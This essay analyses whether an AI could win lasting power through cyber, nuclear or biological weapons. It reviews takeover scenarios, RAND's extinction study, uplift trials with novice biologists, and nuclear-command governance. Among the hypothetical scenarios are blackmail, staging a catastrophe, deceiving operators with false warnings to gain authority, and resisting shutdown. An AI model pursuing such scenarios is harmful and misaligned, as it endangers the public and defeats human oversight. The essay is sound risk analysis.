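An AI also cannot fall ill. A person who releases a contagious disease endangers himself, his family and his country, which gives even a ruthless government a reason to hold back. An epidemic would also leave data centres and power stations standing, whereas a nuclear war could destroy them. A weapon that disables people but spares machines would suit Turchin and Denkenberger's young AI, whose goal is to stop rival projects quickly.

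### Why they make poor instruments of power

Biological weapons are slow, however. If an outbreak began with 100 cases and doubled every week, it would reach 1,600 cases after four weeks and pass 100 million only after twenty. Real outbreaks rarely double so steadily, because people stay at home and governments close borders. The AI would also need months beforehand to get the weapon made. Turchin and Denkenberger guessed that a young AI might have about seven days before its next rival appeared, so an epidemic would usually come too late to prevent a rival from appearing.

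Nobody can aim a contagious disease reliably or call it back. An attacker can confine the harm better with a disease that doesn't pass from person to person, but then has to produce and deliver enough of it to expose every victim. So an AI could hardly have a weapon that both spreads by itself and stays roughly under its control. The hackers behind NotPetya faced a similar problem with software that spread by itself, and they misjudged how far it would go.

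Biological weapons are especially poorly suited to coercion. An AI might threaten to release a pathogen unless governments obeyed. Governments would first have to believe that it had the weapon, but a demonstration would itself be an attack and would give their scientists a sample from which to start work on a treatment. After a release, the AI would have nothing left to offer, because it could not end the outbreak in return for concessions.

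The AI's immunity to disease would also give it only limited protection, because it depends on people who can fall ill. Engineers run power stations, technicians replace failed parts in data centres, and factory workers make the chips. If many of them died or stayed away from work, the AI could lose its electricity. A biological weapon would best suit an AI that no longer needed people, or one so intent on preventing something that it ignored the consequences.

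States have found little use for biological weapons either. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *The Germy Paradox* (2019) notes that several countries ran large programmes, yet nobody has used the weapons in a major way since the Second World War, and the world never seems to have come close. Its main explanation is that the weapons are more expensive and less deadly than people think. It also discusses a taboo against them and the effect of nuclear weapons, which give states another deterrent. These last two explanations may not apply to an AI, which might not share the taboo and would have no nuclear arsenal of its own, but the AI would still face the difficulty of making the weapons.

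### From a plan to a weapon

Making and using a biological weapon involves four broad stages:

- **Planning:** choosing an approach and working out what it requires.
- **Acquisition:** obtaining the materials, the equipment and somewhere to work.
- **Production:** making enough of the weapon, and keeping it effective.
- **Delivery:** getting it to the victims.

An AI could help with planning entirely through a screen. The other stages involve physical things, and acquisition also involves suppliers, who may check orders and customers. As in the earlier calculation of a multi-step attack, a brilliant plan achieves little if a later stage almost always fails.

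Producing biological weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge, or skill that is hard to write down. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) distinguishes three kinds. Somatic knowledge is physical, like the muscle memory of handling a laboratory instrument. Weak tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments that experienced researchers could explain but seldom record. Communal knowledge comes from combining what specialists in several fields know.

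The paper suggests that AI would do little for the first kind but could supply much of the other two. This is plausible because a model trained on a wide range of texts can answer questions across several fields and suggest why an experiment failed. But the quality of its diagnosis depends on how well the user describes what went wrong, and a beginner may not notice the detail that matters.

### What money and staff achieved

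The Soviet Union had the largest biological weapons programme in history. It expanded the programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and hid much of it in apparently civilian institutes. The programme produced weapons and, by most Western estimates, employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 a leak from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged only in 1992 that the military was responsible.

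In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley draws on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists to argue that bioweapons programmes are long, difficult and expensive, and rarely achieve what their sponsors expect, however much they spend. One reason is that living organisms behave unpredictably, because they are sensitive to their surroundings and to how people handle them. Specialised knowledge therefore matters more than it would for a more predictable technology.

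Another reason is organisation. In an earlier article, also called *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley finds that how managers organise the work and the social environment scientists work in can advance a programme or hold it back. Secrecy hinders the work because people who aren't allowed to talk to one another can't pass on what they have learned. She finds the same constraints in smaller programmes, including South Africa's.

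Money and staff therefore did not make the work easy. But the Soviet programme shows that a determined state can produce biological weapons. The Soviet Union never used them in a major war, so nobody knows how well they would have worked. An AI that served such a state would start with far more resources than a beginner using a chatbot.

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult mentioned earlier, is the usual example of what a private group can achieve. In NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Philipp Bleek calls its biological programme the most extensive known outside a government. The cult had money and scientifically trained members, but its attempts to spread disease caused no known deaths. It later killed more than a dozen people with a chemical weapon, a nerve agent it released in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

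Danzig, Sageman and colleagues studied the cult's chemical and biological weapons programmes with the help of insiders in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012). In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, explained the contrast between the two by saying that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria". He thought chemical weapons were the more practical choice for terrorists.

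*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* suggests that AI might have rescued the cult's biological programme. The cult's leading biologist failed at an important step even though he had written instructions, and an AI assistant could have adapted them to his situation and helped him find his mistakes. This would work if he lacked weak tacit knowledge, which someone could have put into words, but much less well if he lacked the feel that Danzig described. An AI could not easily have fixed the cult's poor management unless the leaders had let it run the project.

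Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is more sceptical. She thinks AI does not remove the knowledge barrier, because new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve (George Mason University, 2024). Her argument fits the history of laboratory technology, but it dates from January 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. Researchers can also measure whether a tool creates more problems than it solves for a beginner.

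### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Participants worked alone on five tasks, using harmless substitutes for anything dangerous. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose among leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

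The main test was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. With so few successes, AI's true effect could be almost anything from cutting the completion rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. Specialists and skilled forecasters were also too optimistic, predicting 27% and 12%. Because the tasks proved much harder than expected, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing. The trial is good evidence against a dramatic improvement for beginners, but it cannot rule out a smaller one that might matter.

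Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have reduced success modestly or increased it greatly, though they put the probability that it helped at about 86%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

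The AI group did get further, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. In another task, participants with AI ordered materials faster but no more accurately, because the models' recommendations were often wrong.

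Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. People who have never done a physical task may learn more from watching someone do it than from reading an excellent description.

The trial also suggests that some tacit, hands-on skills may be easier to learn than sceptics think. Experts had expected growing cells to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the beginners managed it using only the internet. They did much worse on later tasks, which required exact choices as well as manual skill.

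A smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States gave a result more favourable to AI. Romero-Severson and colleagues asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a common three-day procedure. Five had the internet and o1, an older OpenAI model, and the other five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without it finished. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without it had finished.

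Chance could easily explain this. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would appear about 26% of the time on the first attempt and about half the time after two attempts. Experts also gave some guidance to participants who got stuck, so it is hard to tell how much anyone would have achieved alone. The researchers call the study a pilot and do not claim statistical significance.

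A model can be confidently wrong about its physical surroundings. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

### Tests on a computer

AI helped beginners much more with tasks that involved no lab work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people without a biology background problems from eight sets, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten had studied subjects such as English or philosophy and answered written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and did longer computing tasks, each either with AI or without it.

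Zhang and colleagues report that people with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is a ratio of odds, so accuracy itself rose by less. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an accuracy of 5% means odds of 5 to 95. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 raises the accuracy to about 18%. This roughly matches the study's adjusted estimate that accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of about three and a half times. That is a large improvement, but people with AI still got most of the problems wrong.

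Participants often did not realise they were wrong. When those with AI said they were completely certain, their average score was only about 45%, compared with 35% for equally certain participants without AI. In a long laboratory project, unlike in a questionnaire, such a confident mistake might waste months of work.

Zhang and colleagues had results from experts for four problem sets, and beginners with AI did better than the experts on three of them. The experts had no AI and 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models alone often did better than beginners using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, models alone scored 49%, while beginners using models scored 25%. Many people apparently rejected good advice or asked the models poor questions.

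AI made no clear difference on one of the long tasks, where the group without it scored 58% and the group with it scored 53%. Both groups had received the key scientific paper, so part of AI's usual advantage may come from finding the right information. The comparison is uncertain, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a later test that gave a very different impression of what beginners can do with AI. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to write a laboratory plan relevant to a biological weapon. Ten used Beam, the American company's new open-weight model, and ten used Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model from China. An expert marked the plans, and 17 of the 20 scored zero. The average was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one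 Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

The company concludes that neither model gives beginners material help, but its test cannot establish this because no participants used the internet alone. The single high score may have come from an unusually able participant, and nobody checked whether the plan would work. Still, people who study terrorism worry about rare successes, which an average hides, and ten people per group are far too few to estimate how often they happen.

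The test shows that a model's own score poorly predicts what its users achieve. Beam scored 52% on a set of questions about practical virology, compared with 21% for human experts, but nine of the ten beginners who used it produced worthless plans.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants | Task | Result with AI | Result with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 beginners | Problems on a computer | Just over 17% correct | About 5% correct |
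| Hong and colleagues | 153 beginners | Core sequence of laboratory tasks | 5.2% finished | 6.6% finished |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 beginners | One laboratory procedure, two attempts | 4 of 5 finished | 3 of 5 finished |
| Reflection AI | 20 beginners | Written plan in five hours | 3 of 20 scored above zero | Not tested |

The percentages measure different things. Zhang and colleagues counted correct answers to separate problems, whereas participants in the main laboratory trial had to complete all three tasks to succeed, which required much more. In their review of the evidence, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) warn against comparing such figures directly for this reason.

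The computer study and the main laboratory trial both used leading models from about mid-2025, so the age of the models does not explain the biggest contrast. It may explain why earlier studies found so little. Chan and colleagues describe an OpenAI test of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement that was not statistically significant. They also describe a RAND exercise in which teams with and without AI produced attack plans of similar quality. Both used much weaker models than those available now.

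The participants differed too. Half the people in the laboratory trial were studying or had studied a biological science, and all received four hours of training in how to use AI. Some people in the computer study had tested models before. Reflection AI chose participants with no scientific education, which may be why so many scored zero. A person who knows enough to ask a precise question and spot a bad answer should get more help from the same model.

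The last explanation, and probably the most important, is the difference between digital and physical work. A user can copy down a model's answer to a written problem without understanding it. In a laboratory, the user must carry out the answer by hand, judge whether the result looks right and describe any failure accurately enough for the model to help. Beginners are bad at all three. If this explanation is right, better models would help less than expected from their test scores, at least until they can watch the work and correct it as it happens.

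Chan and colleagues report one dissenting view, from a later analysis which argues that researchers have exaggerated the barrier of tacit knowledge and that the newest models can accurately guide someone through a demanding laboratory procedure. This is a fair warning against relying on a trial from 2025. But a beginner needs more than accurate guidance, and the large trial measured whether people succeeded, which cannot be determined by assessing the guidance alone.

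Even the laboratory studies tested only parts of production, so a beginner who passed every test would still be a long way from having a weapon. Participants were given equipment and did not have to set up a laboratory, buy suspicious materials or hide what they were doing. None of the four studies tested delivery.

### When do developers think a model is dangerous?

AI companies have to decide how to release a model before such questions are settled. In 2025 OpenAI began to treat some models, including GPT-5 Thinking, as having High biological capability. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models, and Google DeepMind announced that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for chemical and biological risks.

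OpenAI and Anthropic both described their decisions as precautions. They lacked conclusive evidence that their models could take a beginner all the way to a weapon, but they could not rule it out. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic based its decision partly on trials in which its models noticeably improved beginners' attempts at tasks related to acquiring a biological weapon. Such trials have typically had only about eight to ten participants.

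Anthropic also separates help with known chemical and biological weapons from help with novel ones, for which it has a higher threshold. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. Chan and colleagues found no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen that researchers then confirmed in the laboratory.

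The distinction matters for the young-AI argument because Turchin and Denkenberger imagined a fairly simple biological weapon, which would fall on the known side. A model might therefore help with their scenario long before it could invent anything. Anthropic's statement is about well-resourced attackers, so it is compatible with the disappointing results of beginners in a laboratory.

Reflection AI uses a different standard. It rated Beam's biological risk as Limited, which means the model adds little to the risk from comparable open-weight models. This standard helps in deciding whether one more release matters, but it doesn't measure the total risk. If every developer compared its model with one that was almost as capable, each could rate its own contribution as small while the total risk kept growing.

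### Skilled people, states and automated laboratories

A beginner working alone would be among the least useful people an AI could recruit to help with a biological weapon. Chan and colleagues expect lone attackers to gain mainly information and advice, but still to be limited by their lack of skill. Organised groups can do more with the same advice because they can pool skills and equipment. Insiders at a legitimate laboratory are a separate danger because they already have the access that outsiders would need.

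A state programme would probably gain less from AI than beginners would in relative terms, because its scientists already know most of what a model could tell them, but its gain could still matter more. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI raises a beginner's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.4% and a state team's from 50% to 60%. The beginner's chance quadruples while the state team's rises by only a fifth, but the state team gains 10 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for the beginner. A trial with beginners would not detect the state team's gain.

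AI could also help a state with the organisational problems that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes. A model that kept track of every experiment might preserve knowledge when scientists left, or pass it between groups that never met. But the people running a secret programme deliberately restrict what each group knows, and they might refuse to give one system access to everything, particularly if they feared it could leak information or serve somebody else.

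An AI that directed the work itself might also achieve more than one that waits for a beginner's questions. In the computer study, models often did better without their human partners, so the beginners themselves partly limited the results. Skilled staff could follow technical instructions properly and report what they saw. How much this would improve the results is unknown, because the trials with beginners did not test it.

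Automated laboratories could replace some of those staff. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which instructions written by an OpenAI model controlled a laboratory robot, and another system whose robot looked after living cells about as well as people do. These systems did perform particular tasks, but people still had to install the machines, supply them and deal with breakdowns. An AI without its own laboratory would also need access to someone else's, and the owners might ask what the work was for.

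An experienced biologist is much more likely than a beginner to get a procedure right, but also much more likely to recognise what she is making and refuse to continue. An AI that wants to hide its purpose might keep each person's task too small to reveal it, but this would recreate the secrecy that kept scientists in earlier programmes from learning from one another.

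## Would these weapons give an AI lasting power, or only the ability to destroy?

An AI that could start a nuclear war might still be unable to keep a power station running. "Power" covers at least three abilities. An AI can destroy if it can kill people or break things. It can coerce if its threats make people obey. It can govern if people or machines keep doing what it needs, including routine work such as repairing cables and replacing failed chips. Lasting power requires the ability to govern, which these weapons help with least.

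Clausewitz distinguished wars fought to change an enemy's will from wars fought to leave the enemy helpless. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that the two converge, because threatening an enemy's existence is the most powerful way to change its will. But neither kind of war determines who will govern afterwards.

This table applies the distinction to the earlier findings on each weapon.

| Weapon | Destroying | Coercing | Governing |
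|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Considerable, though victims can often repair the damage | Weak in the cases studied so far | Some help, through money, information and access to computers |
| Nuclear | Enormous | Good for deterring a nuclear attack, doubtful for forcing concessions | Almost no help |
| Biological | Potentially enormous, but slow and hard to aim | Poor, because nobody can call off an outbreak | Harmful, because it disables people the AI depends on |

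Cyber weapons would probably kill the fewest people, but they would be the most useful to an AI for governing. Nuclear and biological weapons would mainly let it deprive others of what they have.

### Blackmail

An AI could threaten a catastrophe instead of causing one. Turchin and Denkenberger think that even a benevolent AI might do this to make everybody else accept its plans. The threat would work only if governments believed that the AI had the weapon and would use it, and that obeying was safer than trying to find and disable it.

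The threat also has to keep working. If an AI made one demand a month and governments had a 99% chance of obeying each time, the chance that they would obey every demand for ten years would be only about 30%. After one refusal, the AI would have to either carry out its threat, wrecking the world it wanted to control, or reveal that it was bluffing.

A smaller threat might serve the AI better. Rendall and colleagues mention that an AI could seek bargaining leverage by hacking into critical systems or stealing sensitive information. It could carry out such a threat without ruining itself, and then make another. This might win it a limited concession, such as a promise not to shut it down, though the people who made the promise would have good reason to look for a way out of it.

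### A staged catastrophe

The young AI's plan to stop new rivals by causing a catastrophe requires an independent energy source and a safe location, both of which are hard to secure. The energy source would have to run without fuel deliveries or visits from engineers while much of the economy was stopped. An AI that had arranged all this would probably have controlled land, equipment and workers for some time without interference. The AI with the strongest motive for the plan is weak and has only days to act, so it is the least likely to meet these requirements.

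The plan also works only if the catastrophe hurts the AI's rivals more than the AI. Turchin and Denkenberger note that these rivals might include "brothers" with the same source code, in hidden or scattered locations. If one were in a well-protected government data centre, it could easily outlast the AI that caused the catastrophe. That AI would also lose factories and laboratories it needed to improve itself.

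In their companion paper on AI catastrophes, Turchin and Denkenberger describe another version, which leads more directly to lasting power. An AI still under its makers' control might provoke a nuclear war so that its operators would release it to help them fight. Or it might create a worldwide danger, or predict one that did not exist, and demand full authority by claiming that only it could prevent the disaster.

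In this version, people hand over control and keep running the power stations. The AI needs them to overlook its part in the crisis, to believe that no human institution could cope, and to leave it in charge once the danger has passed. The false prediction requires no weapon. The AI gains control through deception, and a real catastrophe would mostly cause more damage and attract investigators.

### A state that dominates others

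A state already has much of what an AI acting alone lacks, including taxes, police, engineers and a population that mostly obeys it. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that even a narrow AI, one that is good at only some tasks, might give a nuclear superpower a decisive advantage by strengthening its secret service. The service could then make better use of the state's existing armed forces, intelligence and money. They add that this advantage would not be overwhelming, and that using it might require a physical war or dangerous new weapons.

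The scenario assumes that the AI keeps serving the state's aims and that rival nuclear powers cannot or dare not retaliate. It also assumes that the state can govern the people it defeats, which military superiority doesn't guarantee. The United States and its Afghan allies drove the Taliban from power in about two months in 2001, but the Taliban retook the country after twenty years of war.

AI might make an occupation cheaper by watching the population and doing much of the administrative work. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine a worldwide dictatorship built on surveillance, but they expect it to be fragile and think it could collapse completely, because extremely complex societies often do. But that argument is very general, and a government that no longer needed many soldiers, officials or taxpayers to cooperate might be harder to overthrow than past dictatorships.

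*Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, by RAND researchers, concludes that AI is unlikely to trigger a major war directly. It argues that leaders tend to manage crises instead of escalating them, that nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and that institutions and human oversight limit the risk further. These restraints apply to governments and might not hold back an AI acting for itself, although such an AI would usually need a government's forces to fight a major war.

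If a state used AI-run forces to dominate the others, the AI might eventually take that state's place, as Turchin and Denkenberger fear. It would inherit working institutions and people used to following its instructions. Of the scenarios in this literature, this is an AI's most plausible path to lasting power, and it would not require the AI to fire a weapon for its own purposes.

### War between AIs

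If several AIs of similar strength appeared, they might fight one another. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that even two AIs that both wanted the best for people might fight, because they might disagree about what that was. Two AIs with identical goals could avoid a fight if one switched itself off, and two with compatible goals could merge or cooperate. But each would need to know that the other was telling the truth. They could in principle show each other their source code, though either could fake it. They might then settle into a cold war, in which both kept a truce and prepared for it to fail.

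Turchin and Denkenberger expect many AIs to end up in two camps as weaker ones join the strongest, much as two large parties dominate politics in some countries. They admit that even the Cold War didn't fully fit this pattern, since China mostly acted independently of both sides.

A war between two AIs could kill many people even if neither AI was targeting them. AIs that were hidden and spread over many machines could not attack each other precisely, and much of their hardware would be near people's homes. Two military AIs might also define the enemy in opposite ways, with one aiming to kill everyone on side A and the other everyone on side B, so that a war between them would threaten everybody. If both valued human life, each might threaten to torture people unless the other switched itself off.

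These scenarios assume that no AI pulls far ahead and that the AIs cannot verify one another's promises. But AIs of equal strength also have a reason not to fight, because none can expect to win without heavy losses. A long war over shared power grids could easily leave both sides worse off than trade would.

Even the winning AI might not stay in control. To keep ahead of future rivals, it would have to build improved versions of itself, and a new version that failed its tests might be clever enough to resist being switched off. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that the AI would then face the same problem with its successor that people face with it. They also worry that it might never stop arming, since it could always imagine another enemy. They compare this with the Soviet Union, which spent vast sums on its armed forces that could have gone to the workers it claimed to serve. An AI could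 hold power this way for a very long time without ever pursuing the goal it had wanted power for.

### Do the weapons work better together?

An AI could do more by combining cyber access, deception and physical weapons than by using each separately. Cyber access can make deception more convincing, because a false message from a genuine account attracts less suspicion. Deception can get people to provide what software cannot, such as an officer's decision or a technician's work.

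The methods can also interfere with one another. An AI that cuts a government's communications loses a channel it might have used to mislead that government. A nuclear war could destroy the networks the AI runs on, and an epidemic could disable the people it had persuaded to help. Even when the methods don't conflict, each one gives people another chance to discover the plan.

Suppose each method has a 60% chance of working if nobody discovers the plan, but also a 20% chance of exposing the whole plan beforehand. These numbers are invented, and the chances are assumed to be independent.

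| Plan | Success if nobody could discover it | Success with the risk of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| One method | 60% | 48% |
| Three methods, any one of which is enough | 94% | 48% |
| Three methods, all of which have to work | 22% | 11% |

Adding two backup methods appears to help the AI greatly if the risk of discovery is ignored, but it helps very little once that risk is included. A plan that needs every method to work does much worse than a single method. Combining methods can still help if the extra ones are hard to detect, or if one makes another much more reliable. Deception using accounts the AI has already broken into might meet these conditions. Adding a nuclear or biological weapon probably would not, because it involves more people and equipment and gives governments more reasons to look closely.

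### RAND's study of extinction

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025) is the most detailed attempt to work out how much an AI could destroy. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, writes in Scientific American that a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They examined nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate, and asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

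They thought a nuclear war would not kill everyone. The nine nuclear powers have more than 12,000 warheads, but people live in too many places for explosions to reach them all. Even attacks that burned the most fuel-rich places on Earth would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland.

The RAND team was less reassuring about disease. Vermeer calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat, although even one that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. A few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. The main obstacle to extinction is that some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would have to find and kill them by other means. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's more cautious wording that the team could not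 determine whether a pandemic was a likely extinction risk but could not rule it out.

Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, but a few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. This is the most dangerous of the three scenarios, and the report calls it a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of the team's hypothesis. AI's part is less obvious than in the other two scenarios, and the report describes how AI would be instrumental in bringing this one about as unclear.

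RAND also considered attacks that combine these weapons. A second weapon could reach people who had survived the first, so neither would have to kill nearly everyone. Survivors of a collapsed society would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Both effects would add to the destruction, but neither would help an AI that wanted to rule.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such risks, objects that the study gives no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods people had already thought of. This objection is strong for a superintelligence but weaker for the moderately capable AI to which the argument about existing weapons best applies. Readers of the Observatory's reply asked for a concrete example of another method, and one pointed out that RAND had deliberately limited its study to extinction.

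The Observatory's better objection is that conquerors seldom kill everyone. When Germany bombed Rotterdam in 1940, it killed 1,150 people by the Observatory's count, about 0.01% of the Dutch population of nine million, and the Netherlands surrendered. But this comparison leaves out the German army, which had already spent several days fighting its way into the country and then stayed to occupy it. The Blitz of 1940–41 killed about 40,000 civilians in Britain, a much larger share of the population, and Britain, with no German army on its soil, fought on. An AI that could bomb a country but not occupy it would be closer to Germany's position against Britain.

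The objection still shows that we can learn little about the risk of losing control from an estimate of extinction risk. RAND thinks an AI would need four capabilities to exterminate humanity. Two of them, controlling key physical systems and persuading people to help, would matter just as much to an AI that wanted to rule. Such an AI would not need to want everyone dead, or to be able to run without people as long as they kept working for it.

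The Observatory also found more cause for concern in the full report than in Vermeer's summary. By its reading, RAND took seriously the danger of an AI deceiving the people who control nuclear weapons or gaining unauthorised control of the systems. RAND did not count these as extinction risks because it thought people would probably survive a nuclear winter, the long cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause.

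### Electricity, chips and repair

An AI depends on the people it would kill, which is the strongest objection to the idea that it could win by mass killing. According to The Sociable's account of a RAND report, the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died in a pandemic.

How soon this would stop the AI depends on which part failed first. If 10% of its chips failed each year, nobody replaced them, and it could manage with half, it could run for about six and a half years, which might be long enough to build something better. But it would need electricity the whole time, and a typical data centre has only enough backup fuel for a few days. Solar panels or a hydroelectric dam could last longer with few staff, though cooling pumps and cables would still break. New chips would be even harder to get. Rendall and colleagues note that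 a large share of the most advanced ones comes from Taiwan, so a disaster there could cut off the AI's supply even if most of the world escaped.

Robots might eventually replace the people an AI depends on, but they would have to be able to maintain power stations, make chips and build more robots. In a paper on the combination of robotics and advanced AI, RAND researchers warn that millions of robots might one day be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". They add that existing safety practices for software-run machines could reduce the danger if companies applied them properly. Their warning is about robots as attackers, and a robot that can injure someone may not be able to repair a transformer. An AI that killed its human workforce before it had robots to replace them would destroy itself too, and it would have much less reason to kill them once it had those robots.

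The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that an AI could instead hire people with money stolen from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges. This is plausible if the economy is still working. After a nuclear war or a severe epidemic, stolen cryptocurrency would buy very little, and engineers would be busy protecting their families. Hiring people is therefore more likely to work for an AI that avoids causing such a catastrophe.

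A state could offer much more. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor, who imagines an AI sending its source code and engineering instructions to foreign governments that have little to lose, with a promise to help them dominate the world. Such a government could supply power stations, soldiers and a protected place to run. But it could also inspect, alter or switch off its copy of the AI, and other governments could punish it for sheltering the AI. If several governments accepted the offer, the AI would have created its own rivals.

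Hiring people and getting a state's backing are the more credible ways for an AI to hold lasting power in the near future, but it would still depend on humans. It would have to keep its helpers alive, supplied and willing to work. That would make it more cautious about using nuclear and biological weapons and leave people with some bargaining power.

### Disconnection, retaliation and failed bids

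People might respond by cutting an AI off from the internet or electricity. Rendall and colleagues consider it a fallacy that somebody can always shut an AI down, at least if it is a superintelligence, which could spread copies of itself or persuade people to leave it running. A less capable AI would have more trouble avoiding shutdown, since a large model needs specialised computers and governments know where most big data centres are.

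Disconnecting computers to stop an AI would also harm the people who depend on them. Turchin and Denkenberger expect that, as industries lose the ability to work without computers, a shutdown will leave people without food, heating and medicine. Some facilities, such as nuclear plants and dams, become dangerous if nobody maintains them properly. Governments might therefore hesitate to order a general shutdown until the AI had already done serious harm. Isolating particular data centres would be much less disruptive, but it would work only if governments knew which ones the AI was using.

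An AI spread over several countries is hard to retaliate against. It has no capital city to threaten, and a missile aimed at a data centre in another nuclear state could start a war between the two states. Retaliation is more useful against a state that shelters an AI, because that state has territory and a population to lose. The threat of retaliation might be enough to make that state hand the AI over.

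People could also defeat an AI and still suffer a catastrophe. Its autonomous weapons might keep fighting, a nuclear war it had provoked would continue between governments, and an epidemic it had started would spread even after the AI was shut down.

Turchin and Denkenberger warn that an AI with benevolent aims might sacrifice many lives for an enormous future good and never deliver it, as communist governments did. The comparison is loose, but it would apply to any AI confident enough in its plan to start killing people before it knew whether the plan would work.

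Nobody has tested any of this, so the estimates are only as good as the arguments behind them. But to gain lasting power, an AI would have to survive its own attack, hold off its rivals and keep its machines supplied for years, whereas a catastrophe might need only one weapon to work once. If an AI's bid for power led to a catastrophe, the bid would therefore be more likely to have failed than succeeded. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that none of his team's scenarios for human extinction could happen by accident, but an AI could still kill millions of people by accident.

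## What would make these weapons harder for an AI to use?

An attack that needs several steps fails if any one of them fails, so defenders can stop it by blocking one step the AI cannot avoid. For nuclear weapons, that step could be the decision to launch or the information it is based on. For cyber weapons, it is entry to the victim's computers, and for biological weapons, it is getting materials and doing the laboratory work. Governments and companies have measures at all these steps, but several of the best-known measures are promises that nobody can enforce.

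### Keeping the launch decision with people

A government can stop an AI from ordering a nuclear launch by never giving it the authority. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed at a meeting in Peru on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* describes this as a first for the two countries, though it was unclear whether talks or action would follow. Scharre and Depp, who had argued for such a commitment, call it a valuable first step but say much work remains.

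The statement's main weakness is that it covers only the decision itself. A government could keep its word while an AI sorted the sensor data, wrote the assessment and ranked the options.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), passed on 1 December 2025 as Resolution 80/23, is broader. It demands human control and oversight of the whole nuclear command system, but it is not legally binding. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies confirming that AI will not by itself start a decision to use nuclear weapons.

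The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, set out the reasons these states gave:

| State | Vote | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Against | The text ignores AI's possible benefits for nuclear command |
| Russia | Against | Nuclear states should discuss the subject among themselves first |
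| China | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear powers |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text omits risks outside nuclear command and ignores differences between states' systems |

India also abstained, and Israel and North Korea voted against.

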